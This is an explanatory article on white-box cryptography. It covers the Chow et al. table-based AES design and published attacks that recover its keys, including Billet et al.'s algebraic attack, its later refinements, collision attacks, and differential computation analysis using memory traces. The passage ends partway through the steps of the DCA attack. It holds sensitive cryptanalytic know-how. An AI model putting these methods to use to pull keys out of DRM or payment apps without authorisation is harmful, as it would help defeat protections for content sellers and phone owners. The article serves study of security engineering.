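# White-box cryptography and the attacks that extract its keys

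## What white-box cryptography tries to protect, and from whom

White-box cryptography is a branch of software protection. Its designers try to hide a secret key inside an encryption or decryption program so that someone who has the program, reads all its code and watches it run still cannot find the key. Chow, Eisen and colleagues, then at the Canadian company Cloakware, started the field in 2002 with a design for the widely used cipher AES, published in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. Other designers have since published many more schemes for standard ciphers, and attackers have recovered the keys from nearly all of them.

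A film service encrypts each film before sending it, so that a copy intercepted on the way is useless, and its app decrypts the film on the customer's phone or computer. The app needs the key to do this, so the key has to be stored in some form on a machine the customer owns. Most customers never look for it, and one who does may have an ordinary reason. Bos and Michiels, two researchers at the chipmaker NXP, give the example of a subscriber who wants to let a friend watch. In textbook encryption, the sender and receiver trust each other and the attacker listens on the line between them, but the film service has to treat its receiver as a possible attacker.

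### AES-128 in outline

A cipher is a rule for scrambling data, and a key is the secret number that picks one scrambling out of a very large set. A block cipher works on pieces of fixed length. For each key, it pairs every possible input block with its own output block, so anyone who has the key can reverse the scrambling. The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, is the most important block cipher in this field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its rules in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), and only the key is secret. AES-128 uses blocks and keys of 128 bits (16 bytes). There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try one by one.

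AES-128 lays out the 16 bytes of a block in a square of four rows and four columns, which NIST calls the state, and changes the state in ten rounds. A full round has four steps:

- SubBytes replaces each byte with another, using a fixed public table of 256 entries called the S-box. The byte 53 (in hexadecimal) always becomes ed. This is the only step that linear algebra cannot describe.
- ShiftRows leaves the first row alone and rotates the second, third and fourth rows by one, two and three places.
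- MixColumns multiplies each column by a fixed public matrix, so that every new byte in a column depends on all four old ones.
- AddRoundKey combines the state with 16 bytes of key material by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Doing it twice with the same key material restores the original.

The last round leaves out MixColumns. AddRoundKey also happens once before the first round, so the cipher needs eleven round keys of 16 bytes each. It computes them from the key with a public algorithm, and the first round key is the key itself. The algorithm is as easy to run backwards as forwards, so anyone who learns one complete round key, such as the last, can work out the original key. Decryption undoes the steps in reverse order with the same round keys.

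Only AddRoundKey involves the secret key. In the first round, each byte that comes out of the S-box has the form S(x ⊕ k), where x is one byte of the input and k is one byte of the key, so it depends on only 8 of the 128 key bits. After two rounds of mixing, every byte of the state depends on every byte of the input. Someone who sees only the final output therefore cannot exploit the first round's simple structure, but someone who can see intermediate values has a much better chance of doing so.

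### Three attackers

Cryptographers rank attackers by how much of the computation they can observe and alter. Wyseur (2009) describes a black-box attacker as one who knows the algorithm and can examine inputs and outputs, but has no access to the internal details of the execution. In stronger versions, the attacker can also choose the inputs, picking each one after studying the previous result. Designers of ciphers such as AES assume a black-box attacker.

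A gray-box attacker can also observe or disturb the computation, usually on a physical device. With a smart card, for example, the attacker can time the chip, measure the power it draws, or make it produce errors. None of this reveals the key directly. But if the power measurements vary with the byte S(x ⊕ k), the attacker can guess k, predict the byte for many known inputs, and check whether the predictions fit the measurements. Trying all 256 values for each of the 16 key bytes takes 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Below, "gray-box attack" means any attack that uses leaked intermediate information or deliberate errors without an understanding of how the program is built.

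Chow and colleagues assume that the white-box attacker has hostile software running with full privileges on the same machine as the cipher, can watch the program run with its key in place, and can see and change every internal detail. *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, a companion paper about an older cipher, explains that in practice such an attacker can trace any run, examine partial results and keys in memory, analyse the code at leisure, and alter intermediate results to see what happens.

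An ordinary AES program offers no resistance to a white-box attacker. It loads the key into memory, expands it into eleven round keys and reads them as it runs. Chow and colleagues describe two ways to take the key. Malicious software can search memory for a stretch of data that looks more random than its surroundings, as keys do. An easier way is to pause the program with a debugger, the tool programmers use to inspect running code, when it uses the key, and read off the 16 bytes. They estimate that an algorithm that would take 2¹²⁸ operations to break from outside has a strength of essentially zero on a hostile machine. Encrypting the key inside the app only shifts the problem to a second key, which the app needs to decrypt the first. They proposed merging the key into a network of lookup tables so that it never appears in memory as a key.

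### What a protected program should withstand

The first goal of white-box cryptography is resistance to *key extraction*, which the literature often calls unbreakability. Chow and colleagues raise the objection that the owner of a film app can already use it to decrypt films without extracting the key, and they answer that extraction increases the scale of the damage. A customer who keeps using one compromised machine does little damage, but a customer who extracts the key can publish it, and then anyone can decrypt the films on any machine with a standard AES program. The seller therefore wants to confine the customer to the installed copy.

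*WBSLT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines this goal as a game. A generator takes a random key k and other random data and produces a protected program. The attacker receives the program and has at most time τ to guess the key. The design is secure at the level (τ, σ) if every attacker who keeps within that time guesses correctly with probability at most σ. In tougher versions of the game, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of chosen ciphertexts, or for more programs generated from the same key with fresh random data, which is roughly what a group of customers would have if they pooled their copies.

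*One-wayness* is a goal for programs that encrypt. An attacker who receives the program and the encrypted form of a random message should be unable to recover the message. If an AES program met this goal, anyone who had it could encrypt but only the holder of the key could decrypt, so AES would work as a public-key system. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* that a one-way program may still leak a few bits of each message. They think this is arguably tolerable for films, since a pirate who cannot recover large parts of the film has little to distribute. It is less tolerable for a payment credential.

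One-wayness doesn't help with the film app, because the app contains a decryption program. The customer can decrypt by running it, and no definition can forbid that. The seller can still hope to prevent *code lifting*, in which the attacker copies the protected program and uses it unchanged on another device or inside another application. For example, a customer who cannot find the key could send the friend the whole decryption routine instead. Designers try to prevent this by tying the program to one device or to the application around it.

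The two remaining goals make a lifted copy awkward or risky to pass on. An *incompressible* program is very large and works only when complete, so nobody can reduce it to something small enough to share easily. A *traceable* program contains a hidden mark in each customer's copy, so the seller can tell whose copy has turned up on the internet. The mark has to survive any changes the customer makes to the code, and preferably still work if several customers compare their copies and remove the differences.

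All of these goals fail if an attacker extracts the key. The attacker can then decrypt anything the program encrypted, which ends one-wayness. A standard AES program with the extracted key runs on any device, even if the original was tied to one. The only secret data it needs is the 16-byte key, however large the original program was. Those 16 bytes are the same for every customer who had that key, so they carry no mark that identifies a particular customer.

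Resistance to key extraction is necessary, but it gives the seller little protection on its own. Alpirez Bock and colleagues call it folklore in the field that a program that only resists key extraction provides no meaningful security in most uses, because of code lifting. Nearly all the published work is still about key extraction, evidently because designers have not yet managed to prevent it.

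### Who wanted it

The first customers were sellers of digital content, who use digital rights management (DRM) to limit what a buyer can do with a film, song or book. Chow and colleagues name satellite pay television and video on demand among the uses they had in mind. Pay-television companies already used smart cards to put keys into customers' homes. Software had a commercial advantage because, as Chow and colleagues observe in the DES paper, a company can install and update it over a network but can't send a smart card electronically.

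If the seller replaces the protected program regularly, each version has to hold out only until the next one. Chow and colleagues imagine a crack that works for only part of a book or film. They conjecture that no perfect long-term defence exists, and they compare their aims with those of smart cards, which companies kept buying even though attackers regularly broke them, because the added protection was worth the price. This is a much more modest promise than cryptographers usually make. The protected program was also far larger and slower than ordinary AES. A seller could reduce the slowdown by using the program only to unlock other keys, which takes a negligible share of the computing time, and using a conventional cipher for most of the film.

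Phone payments brought a second wave of demand. A phone pays at a shop terminal by short-range radio, and originally a separate secure chip in the phone did the cryptographic work. Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues describe how an Android feature called Host Card Emulation let the phone's main processor do this work instead. Payment apps could then run on phones without access to a secure chip, but their keys were now stored in ordinary software. The 2019 journal article *White-Box Cryptography* adds two uses: controlling which applications a customer can install on a device, and protecting the credentials a device uses to log in to a cloud service.

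The payment case differs from the film case mainly in who the attacker is. The owner of a payment app has no reason to steal from their own account, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe the attacker as a third party, such as someone who has put malware on the phone to spend the owner's money. This changes which security goals matter. Traceability is of little use because the owner is unlikely to hand out copies of the app, and a huge incompressible program is undesirable on a phone. Confidentiality matters more than it does for films, and so does integrity, which means that the attacker can't turn a stored credential into a different valid one. Code lifting is a threat in both cases, since malware can copy the whole app to another phone.

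### Why companies keep their designs secret

In ordinary cryptography the designer publishes everything except the key, but companies that sell white-box software often keep the design secret too. WhibOx is a series of public contests in which designers post protected programs and attackers try to extract the keys. Its organisers report that some companies have developed home-made designs whose security relies on the secrecy of the techniques.

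Shi and colleagues searched the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 papers with concrete white-box designs for AES and ciphers of similar structure. Attackers had extracted the keys from all of them soon after publication. Shi and colleagues propose a new design that, by their analysis, resists the known attacks, but they acknowledge that no design of this kind has a formal security proof. Their evidence therefore covers only the attacks people have thought of so far, and since the earlier designs were all broken quickly, the new one probably won't last long either.

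Keeping a design secret did seem to help protect it for a while. According to Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017), in *White-Box Cryptography*, the attacks that had broken the published schemes required knowledge of how the program represented its data internally, and if the design was unpublished, an attacker could usually get that knowledge only through a great deal of reverse engineering. The return of the gray-box attacker weakened this argument for secrecy. Chow and colleagues had overlooked how much labour it takes to read a computation when they judged smart-card attacks obsolete against software, reasoning that an attacker who can read the computation has no need to measure its power consumption. Bos and colleagues recorded the memory activity of protected programs and analysed the recordings much like a smart card's power measurements, without first learning how the programs worked.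 Charlès and Udovenko (2025), in *Haystack ciphers*, write that many existing protections are open to such attacks, which take minimal human effort and no prior knowledge of the design. They consider secure countermeasures plausibly feasible with available tools, but not clearly achieved.

The security of the secret commercial designs is harder to judge. Bos and Michiels reported that their method extracted the keys from every publicly available white-box program, but they had not tried it on commercial products because no company they knew of had offered one for public testing.

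## Hiding a key in encoded lookup tables, and taking the tables apart

The safest white-box AES program would be one enormous lookup table that lists the output for every possible input under one key. Reading the whole table would reveal no more than running the cipher and observing its inputs and outputs. But the table would need 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes, which is far too large to build. The 2002 design by Chow and colleagues approximates it with about 3,000 small tables, none larger than four kilobytes, and uses secret scramblings to disguise every value that passes from one table to the next. Two years later, attackers found a way to extract the key in minutes by joining some of the tables back together.

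### Cutting AES into tables

A table with an 8-bit input has 256 entries, and every further input bit doubles its size. The designer therefore has to cut AES into steps that take in about one byte at a time. SubBytes already works on single bytes, and so does the key addition before it, so one table can do both jobs:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

Here x is a byte of the state and k is a byte of the round key. In *A Tutorial on White-box AES*, Muir (2013) shows how to regroup the standard steps so that every round begins with its key addition. AES-128 then needs 160 of these tables, called T-boxes, 16 per round. The T-boxes of the last round also add the final round key. ShiftRows needs no table, because the program can read the bytes from their new positions.

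MixColumns is harder to turn into a table because it takes in four bytes at once, and a table with a 32-bit input would need over four billion entries. But MixColumns is linear, so the designer can compute each byte's contribution separately and combine the four with exclusive-or. A table that turns one byte into its 32-bit contribution has only 256 entries. Chow and colleagues merge this table with the T-box in front of it, so a single lookup adds the key byte, applies the S-box and computes that byte's contribution to MixColumns.

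Another table computes the exclusive-or of two nibbles (4 bits each), so it too has 256 entries. Combining the four contributions to one column takes 24 of these lookups.

The program now consists entirely of lookups, but it has no protection yet, because anyone can compare a T-box with the public S-box.

### A four-bit example

A toy cipher with a 4-bit S-box and a 4-bit key shows the weakness and the remedy. In the table below, each hexadecimal digit represents a 4-bit value, and the key is 6.

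| x | S(x), public | T(x) = S(x ⊕ 6) | f⁻¹(x), secret | g(x), secret | T′(x), encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | A | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | D | 3 | C | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | E | 0 | A |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | A | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | B | 5 | B |
| 5 | 0 | B | 5 | E | 6 |
| 6 | A | C | C | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | D | 5 | 7 | B | E |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | F |
| 9 | E | 2 | F | F | 9 |
| A | F | 4 | 6 | 8 | D |
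| B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | F | 8 | D | C |
| D | 7 | 8 | D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| F | 2 | E | A | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the program contains the bare table T. The attacker reads its first entry, T(0) = S(0 ⊕ k) = S(k), and finds the value A. In the public S-box, S(6) = A, so the key is 6. The same method works on a real T-box, where the attacker can also generate all 256 possible versions of the table and see which one matches.

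The remedy is to wrap the table in encodings. An encoding is a secret random bijection, which means a relabelling of the possible values that someone who knows it can undo. The designer picks an input encoding f and an output encoding g and stores

T′ = g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

where the function on the right acts first. To look up the encoded input 0, for instance, the table in effect decodes it to 9, finds T(9) = 2 and writes 2 as 0. The program contains only the last column of the table above, so it never handles the 9 or the 2.

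An attacker who has only T′ cannot tell which key it contains. For the encoded input 0, the S-box received 9 ⊕ 6 = F. If the attacker wrongly guesses that the key is 1, the S-box would still receive F if 0 decoded to E, since E ⊕ 1 = F. Adjusting every other entry of f⁻¹ in the same way gives a valid input encoding that is consistent with the whole table. There are 16! ways to relabel sixteen values, about 2.1 × 10¹³. For each key and each choice of f, exactly one g produces T′, so every one of the 16 keys fits the table in 16! ways.

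Muir explains that the argument also applies to the key-dependent tables of the real design, where the encodings act on nibbles and can absorb the two halves of the key byte. Any of the 256 key bytes could equally well have produced a given table. In their paper on DES, Chow and colleagues call this property local security and compare it with a one-time pad, an encryption method in which every possible message fits a given ciphertext. But they add that an attack "must be non-local", meaning that it has to use more than one table.

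The next table has to undo the encoding. If T feeds into a table R, the designer stores R′ = h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹, and g cancels when the program runs one table after the other. Chow and colleagues use 4-bit encodings throughout to keep the exclusive-or tables small. Each exclusive-or table takes its two inputs from different tables and has to decode them separately, so with 8-bit encodings it would need 65,536 entries instead of 256.

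### Mixing bijections and external encodings

Chow and colleagues knew that nibble encodings alone were not enough, because they had found attacks on versions of their design that used nothing else. Muir explains one of these attacks by writing the AES S-box as a 16-by-16 table and looking at the left nibble of each entry in the first row. The values 6 and 7 appear four times each, F appears twice, and six other values appear once. An output encoding changes the values but not how often each one repeats. By matching these patterns of repetition, an attacker can line up the rows and columns of an encoded table with those of the public S-box and recover the output encodings. This does not reveal the key byte in that table, but the output encodings of one round determine the input encodings of the next, and an attacker who knows both the input and output encodings of a table can recover its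 key byte.

The design adds *mixing bijections* to destroy these patterns. A mixing bijection is an invertible linear map in which each output bit is the exclusive-or of several input bits. One kind mixes the 8 bits that enter a T-box, and another mixes the 32 bits that come out of MixColumns. Undoing the 32-bit mixing takes an extra set of tables, which roughly doubles the number of tables in a round.

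The cipher's input and output also need protection. Chow and colleagues describe an attack that finds a complete round key with about 2¹³ one-round encryptions if the first-round tables take unencoded input. They therefore add external encodings F and G, so that the program computes G ∘ E ∘ F⁻¹ instead of the AES encryption E. Another part of the application, or a server, has to apply F beforehand and remove G afterwards. Designers also use external encodings to make a copied program less useful.

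The finished design has these tables:

| Purpose | Input and output | Number | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key byte, S-box and share of MixColumns | 8 to 32 bits | 144 | 147,456 |
| Undoing the 32-bit mixing | 8 to 32 bits | 144 | 147,456 |
| Exclusive-or within the rounds | 8 to 4 bits | 1,728 | 221,184 |
| External encodings, including the last round's T-boxes | 8 to 128 bits | 32 | 131,072 |
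| Exclusive-or for the external encodings | 8 to 4 bits | 960 | 122,880 |

Together the tables take up 770,048 bytes, and encrypting one block takes 3,104 lookups. The ordinary AES program that Chow and colleagues use for comparison needs 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations.

Chow and colleagues tried to estimate the security of the encoded tables by counting how many different combinations of hidden parts would produce exactly the same table. The exclusive-or tables were the weakest, with about 2⁴⁸ combinations each. A computer of the time could try that many in about three days, although Chow and colleagues did not see how an attacker would recognise the right one. They warned that such counts mean little if an efficient attack can avoid the search. They also noted that the count for a group of tables might depend on where one draws the group's boundary, and they left attacks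 on several tables at once for others to study.

### The 2004 attack

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, took up exactly this problem. The three researchers, who did the work at France Télécom and presented it at a conference in 2004, drew the boundary around the tables that process one column in one round. Four encoded bytes go in and four encoded bytes come out. All the encodings between the tables inside this boundary cancel, and so does the 32-bit mixing. That leaves one secret 8-bit bijection on each input byte, called P, and one on each output byte, called Q. The first output byte is

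y₀ = Q₀(02·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ 03·T₁(P₁(x₁)) ⊕ T₂(P₂(x₂)) ⊕ T₃(P₃(x₃)))

The numbers 02 and 03 are the public multipliers of MixColumns, which uses a byte arithmetic where addition is exclusive-or and multiplying by a fixed non-zero byte is linear and reversible. The attacker cannot see the values inside the brackets, but can run these tables on any four input bytes and record the results.

The attacker begins with the output encoding Q₀. They hold x₁, x₂ and x₃ fixed and let x₀ run through all 256 values. The output then has the form Q₀(u ⊕ c), where u runs through every byte value and the constant c is the combined contribution of the other three bytes. Next they change x₁ and repeat the run, which changes only c, to c ⊕ β. By comparing the two runs, the attacker obtains the rule Q₀ ∘ ⊕β ∘ Q₀⁻¹, where ⊕β means exclusive-or with β. This rule turns each encoded value into the encoded form of a value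 that differs by β. The attacker does not know β, but by trying every value of x₁ they collect the rules for all 256 possible βs.

The encoding g from the toy example shows what an attacker can learn from these rules. If β is 1, the encoded values 7 and C change places, because g writes 0 as 7 and 1 as C. The other pairs that swap are 0 and A, 5 and E, 1 and B, 3 and F, 8 and 6, D and 2, and 9 and 4. An attacker who sees these swaps does not know that β is 1, but does know that the two hidden values behind each pair differ by the same amount in every pair.

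With the full set of rules, the attacker can give every encoded value a label that respects all these differences. They choose eight rules that can be applied one after another to produce all the others, and assign each of the eight its own bit. Every other rule gets the exclusive-or of the labels of the rules that make it up. The attacker then gives each rule's label to the value that the rule sends the encoded value 00 to. These labels differ from the true hidden values only by an *affine* map, which is a linear map followed by exclusive-or with a constant. In the toy cipher, this cuts the number of candidates for g from 16! to 322,560. In AES, it removes the whole non-linear part of the encoding and takes at most 2²⁴ steps for each Q.

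Each input encoding P is the inverse of an output encoding Q from the previous round, so applying the same procedure to that round strips the non-linear part of the input encodings. Only the S-boxes, which are public, remain non-linear. To find the affine parts, the attacker compares how the same input byte affects two output bytes. For example, x₀ affects both y₀ and y₁, but MixColumns multiplies its contribution by 02 in y₀ and by 01 in y₁. Combining this comparison with the corresponding one for x₁ gives a matrix of the form A₀ ∘ Λ ∘ A₀⁻¹, where A₀ is the linear part of Q₀ and Λ is multiplication by one of only 16 possible bytes. The attacker can then solve linear equations to find A₀, except for one unknown factor.

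To find that factor and a constant that is still missing, the attacker tries all 65,536 combinations of two bytes. For each combination, they undo the supposed output encoding and then the S-box. If the guess is right, the result is P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀, which is affine. Billet and colleagues checked that a wrong guess never leaves an affine map. The test is reliable because the S-box is strongly non-linear, a property that also protects AES against outsiders.

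The attacker can now compute k₀ as the exclusive-or of P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀, known from this round, and P₀(x₀), known from undoing the output encoding of the previous round. Repeating this for all the bytes gives the round key, although the bytes may be out of order if the designer has shuffled them. Billet and colleagues therefore recover the keys of two consecutive rounds and use the public algorithm that links round keys to put the bytes in order. This involves the encodings of three rounds. With 16 encodings per round and 2²⁴ steps for each, the total is 3 × 2²⁸, or about 800 million steps, which they rounded up to 2³⁰.

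External encodings do not stop this attack, because the attacker can work entirely on the middle rounds. Soon after the DES design appeared, Jacob, Boneh and Felten had shown how to extract its key through the poorly protected outer rounds. Billet and colleagues explain that the AES design's external encodings prevent that earlier attack.

Later work greatly reduced the computation the attack needed. In 2012 Tolhuizen found a faster way to strip the non-linear parts. Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues then sped up the remaining stages in *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation* (2014). Much of the computation had gone into testing whether candidate maps were affine, which took 256 evaluations per map. Every affine map f satisfies f(a ⊕ b) = f(a) ⊕ f(b) ⊕ f(0), and checking this for a single pair rules out almost every wrong candidate with only four evaluations. The total fell to 2²², about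 four million steps, and the non-linear encodings, which had looked like the core of the protection, now added almost no work to the attack.

Lepoint and colleagues also describe a second attack with the same work factor, which starts from *collisions*. The attacker varies x₀ alone, then x₁ alone, and looks for cases where the two runs give the same encoded output byte. An encoding never gives two different values the same label, so the hidden bytes must be equal too. Chow and colleagues had noticed this and used it against weakened versions of their own design. Each collision gives a linear equation that relates the unknown outputs of two S-boxes:

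02·(S₀(α) ⊕ S₀(0)) = 03·(S₁(β) ⊕ S₁(0))

Here S₀ and S₁ stand for the whole path from the encoded input to the output of the S-box, and α and β are the two inputs that collided. The four output bytes give 1,020 such equations for 510 unknowns. In every experiment, solving them left the attacker only 65,536 candidates for S₀ to try. Lepoint and Rivain (2013) report in *Another Nail in the Coffin of White-Box AES Implementations*, a separate account of this attack, that it recovers the secret external encodings as well as the key.

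### The repairs and how they failed

The 2004 attack led researchers to look for designs that would resist it. Bringer, Chabanne and Dottax tried adding disturbances to AES to hide its algebraic structure, and De Mulder, Wyseur and Preneel broke their design in 2010. Two other repairs are more instructive because they changed the encodings themselves.

Xiao and Lai proposed wider encodings in 2009. Each of their tables processes two bytes at a time and contains two key bytes, two S-boxes and half of a MixColumns step, with a secret encoding across all 16 input bits and another across all 32 output bits. A large matrix multiplication connects one round to the next. The tables for the first nine rounds take up about 19 megabytes. A random bijection on 32 bits would be far too large to store, so Xiao and Lai made all the encodings linear. They argued that this design would withstand the 2004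 attack.

De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel (2013), in *Cryptanalysis of the Xiao – Lai White-Box AES Implementation*, found another attack, which relies on the fact that a linear map always sends zero to zero. The AES S-box sends the byte 52 to 00, so a table outputs zero only when both S-boxes receive 52. The attacker searches the table for the input that produces zero, which is the linearly encoded form of the two key bytes, each XORed with 52. Shifting the table by this input removes the key, leaving a pair of known S-boxes between two unknown linear maps.

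The existing linear equivalence algorithm can recover such maps. The attacker guesses what the first map does to two inputs. Because the map is linear, the guess also fixes its value on their exclusive-or. Passing these values through the known S-boxes gives values of the second map. That map is also linear, so these values determine more of its values, which in turn give more values of the first map. A wrong guess soon produces a contradiction. Used directly, the algorithm would take at least 2⁴⁴ steps for each table and return 128 possible answers. De Mulder and colleagues used information from the connection to the next round to identify the right answer, and reduced the total work to about 2³². That is four times the work of the original attack on the much smaller 2002 design, which they say takes a modern PC a few minutes.

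Karroumi's 2010 repair disguised the cipher instead. AES treats bytes as elements of a number system with 256 members, which can be written in several equivalent ways. Rewriting every step of AES in one of these other forms gives a *dual* cipher, which does the same job on translated data. For each column of each round, Karroumi chose a secret translation from a set of 61,200, then applied the encodings of Chow and colleagues. He argued that an attacker would have to guess the translations, which would increase the work needed for the 2004 attack to 2⁹³ operations.

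Lepoint and colleagues proved that Karroumi's design is the same as Chow and colleagues' 2002 design. Translating the input and running the dual cipher gives the same result as running AES and translating the output, so one can move the translations out of the cipher and into the encodings on either side. Each translation is an invertible linear map, and those encodings already contain a random secret one, the mixing bijection. Combining the two gives another random invertible linear map. So every program that Karroumi's method produces is one that Chow and colleagues' method could have produced, and an attacker can extract the key in 2²² steps without knowing that the designer used a dual cipher.

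Researchers have also adapted the 2004 method to other ciphers. According to *Cryptanalysis of a white-box SM4 implementation based on collision attack*, they have used attacks based on it against all the proposed white-box versions of SM4, a Chinese standard.

### A different cipher and a different kind of encoding

By 2022 some designers had concluded that AES itself was part of the problem. An alternative to encoding small tables is to use *self-equivalences*, pairs of maps that can be placed before and after a step without changing the result. For example, when a computer adds two numbers of fixed length, flipping the top bit of one number flips the top bit of the sum, so flipping that bit of the sum again restores the original result. The designer merges such maps into the neighbouring steps, which contain the key, and leaves the non-linear step as it is. But *Unboxing ARX-Based White-Box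 Ciphers* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AES S-box has only 2,040 affine self-equivalences, which is too few to hide a key.

Addition has many affine self-equivalences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the numbers being added. This made Speck, a lightweight cipher that uses addition, rotation and exclusive-or instead of an S-box, an attractive candidate. Vandersmissen, Ranea and Preneel built a version of Speck protected with affine self-equivalences, but they also found an attack on it, because the matrices of these self-equivalences consisted mostly of zeros.

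Their next design hid this structure. In *Implicit White-Box Implementations*, Ranea, Vandersmissen and Preneel replaced each round with an *implicit function*, a set of equations P(x, y) = 0 that hold exactly when y is the correct output for x. To run a round, the program substitutes the known input x and solves the linear equations that remain in the bits of y. The equations do not show the separate steps of the round. This form also allows quadratic input encodings, which involve products of two bits and are harder to undo than affine ones. The encodings act on the whole block instead of on nibbles or bytes. The designers argued that the known algebraic attacks would fail, and they insisted on external encodings at both ends.

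Biryukov, Lambin and Udovenko broke this design the following year in *Cryptanalysis of ARX-based White-box Implementations* (2023). They began with the simpler case where the designer leaves out one of the external encodings, say the one on the output. The last round then consists of an unknown quadratic map followed by known Speck operations and one unknown round key. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and, for each, lists every bit and every product of two bits. For the smallest version of Speck, with a 32-bit block, the list has 529 terms, including a constant. The attacker guesses the lowest bit of the round key and works backwards through the addition to get one bit of the quadratic map's output. If the guess is right, that bit is a fixed combination of the 529 terms on every input, which the attacker can check with linear algebra. The attacker finds the rest of the key the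 same way, one bit at a time.

With both external encodings in place, Biryukov and colleagues ignored the equations and treated each encoded round as a black box that they could run on any input, so it did not matter how well the designers had disguised the formulas. They also found that the quadratic encodings were much simpler than they looked. Up to affine changes, the encodings from the designers' own code contained at most three independent quadratic functions, each consisting of one or two products of bits.

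Their attack locates these few products by adding up outputs over sets of eight related inputs, which always gives zero for a quadratic function. It then reconstructs the quadratic encoding and removes it, leaving an addition between two affine encodings. Taking this apart in several consecutive rounds gives the key. The attack's running time grows roughly as the sixth power of the word length, which is half the block length. The researchers carried out the attack on versions of Speck with 32-bit and 64-bit blocks. Tang and colleagues later extracted keys from both Speck designs, without one of the external encodings, by analysing recordings of the values in memory.

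Biryukov and colleagues conclude that a single round of a cipher like Speck is too weak to serve as a white-box round. They still consider implicit functions an interesting tool, but the method needs a round function with a simple implicit form and many quadratic self-equivalences. They know of no suitable candidate outside this family of ciphers.

### Why secret tables do not add up to a secret program

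Local security rests on an analogy between an encoded table and a one-time pad, which is secure only if it is used once. In the 2002 design, every internal encoding appears twice, at the output of one table and, inverted, at the input of the next. An attacker who guesses a wrong key for one table can always find encodings consistent with that table, but the same encodings must also be consistent with the neighbouring tables.

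Reuse alone would not expose the keys. In a chain of the toy tables above, where each table feeds a single nibble into the next and both ends have secret encodings, every guess at the keys fits some choice of encodings, so the attacker cannot tell which guess is right. The weakness comes from mixing. When an output depends on several inputs through exclusive-or, the attacker can hold some inputs still, vary another, and learn which hidden values differ by equal amounts. Every cipher needs mixing because it makes each output bit depend on the whole key and the whole input.

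The designer also cannot control which tables the attacker studies together. Karroumi's translations and the 32-bit mixing of the 2002 design disappear when the attacker treats a well-chosen group of tables as one function, although they look like extra obstacles in a single table. Only the encodings on the group's inputs and outputs matter, and size limits these. A completely random bijection must be narrow because its table needs an entry for every input. A wide encoding needs a short description, such as a matrix or a few products of bits, which gives the attacker algebraic structure to use. Chow and colleagues chose narrow random encodings, Xiao and Lai chose wide linear ones, and the Speck designers chose wide quadratic ones with few products. The restriction to linear maps was so severe in the Xiao–Lai design that a single table already contained most of what the attacker needed, so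 even local security failed.

None of these attacks rules out a secure white-box AES program. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can make every program reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and opponents of white-box cryptography sometimes cite this result. Muir objects that the theorem shows only that some programs cannot be protected this way, and that there is no evidence that common ciphers are among them. Billet and colleagues thought their own attack showed that the task was hard but not that it was impossible. The single table with 2¹²⁸ entries would hide the key as well as any black box does, but it remains an open question whether a program small enough to store can do the same.

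## Differential computation analysis, which finds keys in memory traces

An attacker has to know what each encoded table does to take it apart. In 2015 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen published differential computation analysis (DCA), a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They presented it the following year at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. DCA adapts a statistical attack on smart cards to recordings of a program's memory activity.

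### Power analysis of smart cards

The transistors in a chip draw current when they switch, so the power a chip uses depends slightly on the data it is processing. In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* how to extract keys from this effect. They placed a small resistor in the chip's power supply and measured the voltage across it, using equipment that cost less than $400. Each run of the cipher produced a trace with thousands of measurements. In a trace from a smart card running DES, an older standard cipher, all sixteen rounds were clearly visible.

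The influence of a single data bit is much harder to see. In one experiment it was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that moment. Kocher and colleagues made it visible by averaging. In DES, an attacker who knows the output and guesses six key bits can predict one bit inside the last round. The attacker makes this prediction for every recorded run and sorts the traces into two groups by whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1. The attacker then averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.

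The rule that predicts the bit is called the selection function. If the guess is wrong, its predictions are right only about half the time, so the two piles are practically random and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds more traces. If the guess is right, the bit was 1 in every run in one pile and 0 in every run in the other, so the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit.

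The attacker does not need to know where the spikes will appear, because the averaging reveals them. Kocher and colleagues therefore warned that the attack could run automatically with little or no information about the device. They had already used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products.

### Recording memory instead of power

An attacker could apply power analysis to a white-box program by installing it on a smart card and measuring the card's power consumption. *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough* (Teuwen, 2016) starts from this idea and improves on it by recording the computation directly, which a white-box attacker can do. Bos and colleagues used Pin and Valgrind, tools that insert extra instructions into a program while it runs and that programmers normally use to find memory errors. They wrote extensions that log the address and content of each memory access.

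These logs are much better than power measurements because they record every bit exactly. The power a smart card uses to move a byte typically depends on how many of its eight bits are 1, so the bytes 03 and C0 look the same. The attacker writes the logged bytes out as a row of zeros and ones and treats each bit as a separate measurement. To get the same information from a chip, an attacker would have to open it and put a needle on each wire.

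Against AES-128, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker records one complete run and plots it, with memory addresses on one axis and time on the other. AES-128 usually shows up as nine similar patterns followed by a shorter one, and DES as sixteen. This identifies the cipher and the part of the run that contains the first round.
2. The attacker runs the program on many random inputs and records one kind of data, such as the bytes it writes to its working memory. The lowest byte of each address it reads also works, because the address of a table entry depends on the value the program is looking up.
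3. The attacker guesses one key byte k, computes S(x ⊕ k) for each input byte x, and picks one of the eight bits of the result as the prediction.
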